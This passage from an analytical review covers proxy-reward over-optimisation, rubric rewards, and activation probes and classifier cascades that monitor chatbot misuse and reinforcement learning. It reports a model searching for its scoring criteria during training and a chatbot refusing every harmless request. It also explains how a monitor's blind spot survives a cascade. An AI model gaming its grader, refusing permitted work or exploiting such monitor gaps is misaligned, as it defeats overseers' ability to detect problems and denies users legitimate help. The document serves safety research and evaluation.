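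One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true value of 16. Optimisation could first pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the true value peaks at 20. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the true value is 14.1, lower than at the start. Revenue and engagement increase all the way, so the reward keeps rising even while the true value falls.

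The loss in this example is modest because the unlisted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be made as large as one likes under these conditions:

- The true value and the use of resources both increase continuously with every attribute.
- The reward increases continuously with each listed attribute, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, for every u.)
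- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough.

This result holds even when the true value is a plain sum. It covers any continuous reward function that increases with the listed attributes, including nonlinear ones with products, so adding interactions between listed attributes cannot protect an unlisted one.

The conditions fit language models only loosely. Completeness competes with concision because a reader's attention is limited, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw one rise as the other fell. But some unlisted qualities may improve along with listed ones. Developers also rarely optimise without limit, although in the medical experiments a stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only at the point where the model stopped learning. The ordinary reward model that Mu and colleagues keep in the sum offers another protection, since it may still reward qualities that no rule mentions.

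### Inspecting and extending the list

Defenders of named features can reply that people can read the list, find its faults and add to it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for such faults before any training by editing 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and recalculating the reward. Mentioning a specific medical item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it. When each group of criteria included a condition that could cancel the group's credit, the same recommendation lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

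Named rules are also quick to correct. Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on human safety comparisons, and the chatbot trained with it refused every harmless request in their evaluation. This happened because too few of the comparisons had a refusal as the worse answer to a harmless request. The researchers found the problem only after reinforcement learning and had to change the data and train again. Refitting the weights of the rule-based reward, by contrast, takes a few minutes on a laptop.

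A named feature is only as reliable as the model that scores it. Mu and colleagues' largest grader judged propositions correctly 94% of the time, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. A feature's weight can also mislead. On the same preference data, Go and colleagues found a weight of +0.18 for readability when GPT-3.5 scored the attributes and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did. Because the attributes overlap, logistic regression can divide the weight among them in different ways, so a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike readable answers.

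Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which extending the list is certain to help. The person must update the reward often enough, relative to how fast the system changes the world, and must list the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The system must not waste resources. If it also leaves unlisted attributes unchanged between updates, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly listing the attributes that matter most and least by the same measure. All of this assumes that the person can see every attribute that matters, including those not yet on the list.

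Several methods change rubrics before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits random criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to satisfy the rubric with a fixed template but does not add criteria the rubric lacks. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such updates respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, and looks for ways to exploit a rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

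## Monitors in deployed systems

A monitor for a popular chatbot has to screen every conversation using little compute, raise very few false alarms and handle more varied text than any benchmark contains. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of probes for these conditions. Google DeepMind selected a nonlinear probe and Anthropic a linear one, and both pair the probe with a language model that checks part of the traffic.

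### Gemini's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid because such requests closely resemble legitimate security work, such as checking code for vulnerabilities. The probes read activations from halfway through the model. The training set had 3,175 examples, mostly short prompts, and every test set differed from it systematically. The long harmless prompts were padded with code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attack prompts were made in a similar way.

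The main designs differ in how they treat each token and how they combine tokens:

- The linear mean probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt.
- The linear moving-average probe uses the same kind of weights but keeps a running average, in which each new token counts for half, and reports the highest value it reaches.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a two-layer MLP before taking an attention-weighted average.
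- MultiMax also starts with an MLP, but each of its heads keeps only the highest-scoring token.
- The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

The table gives error rates in percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, is included for comparison.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
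|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Averaging dilutes a short attack in a long prompt, even when the average is weighted. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens and each gets 148 times as much attention weight as an ordinary token. The attack receives 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

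Taking the highest value avoids dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If every harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a 1,000-token prompt would set off the monitor 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum is a compromise that reduces the influence of a single odd token. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

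### Nonlinear features or better use of tokens?

For long prompts, the gain came mainly from how the probes combine tokens. Replacing the linear probe's plain average with a moving average cut the share of long attacks it missed from 99% to under 2%, with no nonlinear processing of the activations. The attention probe, which had an MLP, still missed 88% of them.

Nonlinearity may have helped reduce false alarms. The linear moving-average probe wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the rolling attention probe. But the two probes also weight tokens differently, so the MLP may not be the reason. Separating these causes would require an MLP probe that averages its token scores and a linear probe that uses rolling windows, and the main results include neither.

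The linear baseline was also weak. On public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the lower score to settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Their best designs reached about 0.975 on those datasets, so a well-trained linear probe would probably have narrowed the gap on cyber misuse too.

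The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The final design contains an explicit interaction, since it multiplies one weighted sum of the MLP's outputs by a smooth, always positive function of another such sum. Its overall error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling attention probe. This difference is well within the uncertainty, so the extra product brought no measurable gain over an MLP with good token combination.

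### How certain the Gemini results are

Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then used resampling to estimate how often repeating this procedure would change the ranking. The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

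These figures reflect chance variation in training but not the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The published percentages suggest there were 231 long attacks. If so, the selected probe's 3% miss rate represents seven prompts and has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

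The overall error is a weighted average that gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses, and it can hide a near-total failure. When the researchers cut the weight on misses to a fifth of its usual value and reset the thresholds, the ordinary attention probe ranked third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it missed 92% of long attacks.

Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error. The probe classifies a prompt when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of prompts. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers traced the trade-off between cost and error on the test data, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is. Their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini, but the error rates were measured on test sets, not in live use.

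### Anthropic's linear first stage

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for low-compute ways to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. A linear probe on the average activation again did poorly, performing worse than a classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. A linear moving-average probe did slightly better than a classifier that used 2%.

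Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked even better, matching the performance of a separate classifier that uses about 25% as much compute as the main model. That layer is nonlinear, but it can also gather information from the whole prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from nonlinearity. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

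Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap monitors to decide which prompts a full-sized classifier should check. The expected cost per harmless prompt is

C = C_1 + f·C_2

where C_1 is the cost of the cheap monitor, C_2 the cost of the large classifier and f the share of harmless prompts that reach it. With illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model for the probe and 100% for the large classifier, checking 5% of prompts costs 5.1%. The best combinations cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on fixed test data.

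The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts this idea into a form ready for production, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model it protects.

1. A linear probe scores every exchange, using activations from all layers.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.
3. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times Haiku's.

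For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting them. The table compares the system with earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries flagged |
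|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then Haiku | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and Haiku | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it adds little compute. Anthropic puts the whole system's extra compute at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of these classifiers. The first generation also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That figure has since fallen to 0.05%, but the probe does not explain the drop, since two designs without a probe flagged even less traffic.

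The evidence that the probe improves reliability is weaker. At the vulnerability rate for the small classifier followed by Haiku, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about half the time. Better evidence comes from roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers. On these, the linear probe nearly matched Haiku, and averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why the combination works.

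The probe performed worse when it used fewer layers, as one would expect if some useful features are easier for a linear probe to read at particular depths. Training on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve it. This plateau could be due to features that a linear probe cannot read, but it could also be due to mislabelled examples or missing information, and the paper does not compare the probe with a nonlinear one on the same activations.

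Anthropic has continued to use probes. According to Cyber Security News, it introduced six probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 to detect cyber misuse by reading activations.

### How a blind spot survives a cascade

Suppose a cascade monitors a million chatbot exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. A linear probe detects 800 of these but scores the other 200 as confidently safe, because they involve an interaction between features that it cannot represent. The probe sends 5% of all exchanges to a larger classifier, which catches 95% of the harmful ones it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

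| Type of exchange | Total | Sent to the larger classifier | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, recognised by the probe | 800 | 800 | 760 |
| Harmful, in the probe's blind spot | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,200 | 492 |

The cascade catches 76% of harmful exchanges, but a developer who checked only the traffic that reached the larger classifier would estimate that it catches 95%. Even a perfect larger classifier would raise the cascade's catch rate only to 80%. Averaging the two scores does not help, because the larger classifier never scores the 200 exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this weakness, which also affects early exit in polynomial probes and the cascade for high-stakes conversations.

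Random sampling can reveal the problem. If the developer also sends the larger classifier 1% of the remaining 950,000 exchanges, its workload rises by 19% and the sample contains about two cases from the blind spot. Sampling stops hardly any of these cases, but it lets the developer estimate that there are about 200 in all. The estimate is rough, since there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none. Reviewers would also have to pick out the real cases from about 95 false alarms.

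In Gemini's cascade, a very high score is final, so the language model cannot correct it if it is a false alarm. Claude's cascade instead sends every exchange with a high score to Haiku, which can correct false alarms. This check is useful because the linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

### What live traffic leaves out

The 0.05% flag rate includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of queries were false alarms. The rate does not measure misses, since a monitor that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero and miss every harmful exchange. Measuring misses requires people to label exchanges the monitor let through. If one such exchange in 10,000 were harmful, they would have to read 10,000 on average to find one. Developers therefore rely on collected attacks and paid testers, but these may not cover an unusual combination of features that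 nobody anticipated.

A developer can make a monitor miss fewer harmful requests by letting it block more harmless ones. Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems, and they may not be probes. Lowering the threshold is an inefficient way to fix a monitor's blind spot, because the monitor must then also flag every harmless request that scores higher than the harmful ones it was missing.

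Whether a request is harmful sometimes depends on information outside the conversation. Anthropic notes that breaking into a computer system can be either an attack or an authorised security test, depending on who is doing it and with whose permission. The monitor has to detect both an intrusion and a lack of permission. If nothing in the text reliably indicates permission, linear and nonlinear probes on the model's activations will both fail. Anthropic chose to block such requests until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users only.

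These systems also monitor misuse by users, so their results are weak evidence about over-optimisation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

### Monitoring reinforcement learning at Anthropic

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using activations to monitor reinforcement learning. The developers started with SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest value reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning groups.

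The process found an episode in which the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, a fault in the training setup had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way but never used the features directly as a training signal.

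A feature for deception can be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because it is reading about deception or writing a story about it. The grouping step separates these cases, which a single feature can't do. Claude removed the harmless groups before people reviewed the rest. A filter like this is necessary because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent features, 63% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one.

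The published cases show that activation monitoring can find real problems during training, but the system card gives no miss rate for the process. It does report that a related difference-in-means probe, meant to detect whether the model recognised that it was being tested, was noisy and agreed only weakly with a method that translates activations into written descriptions.
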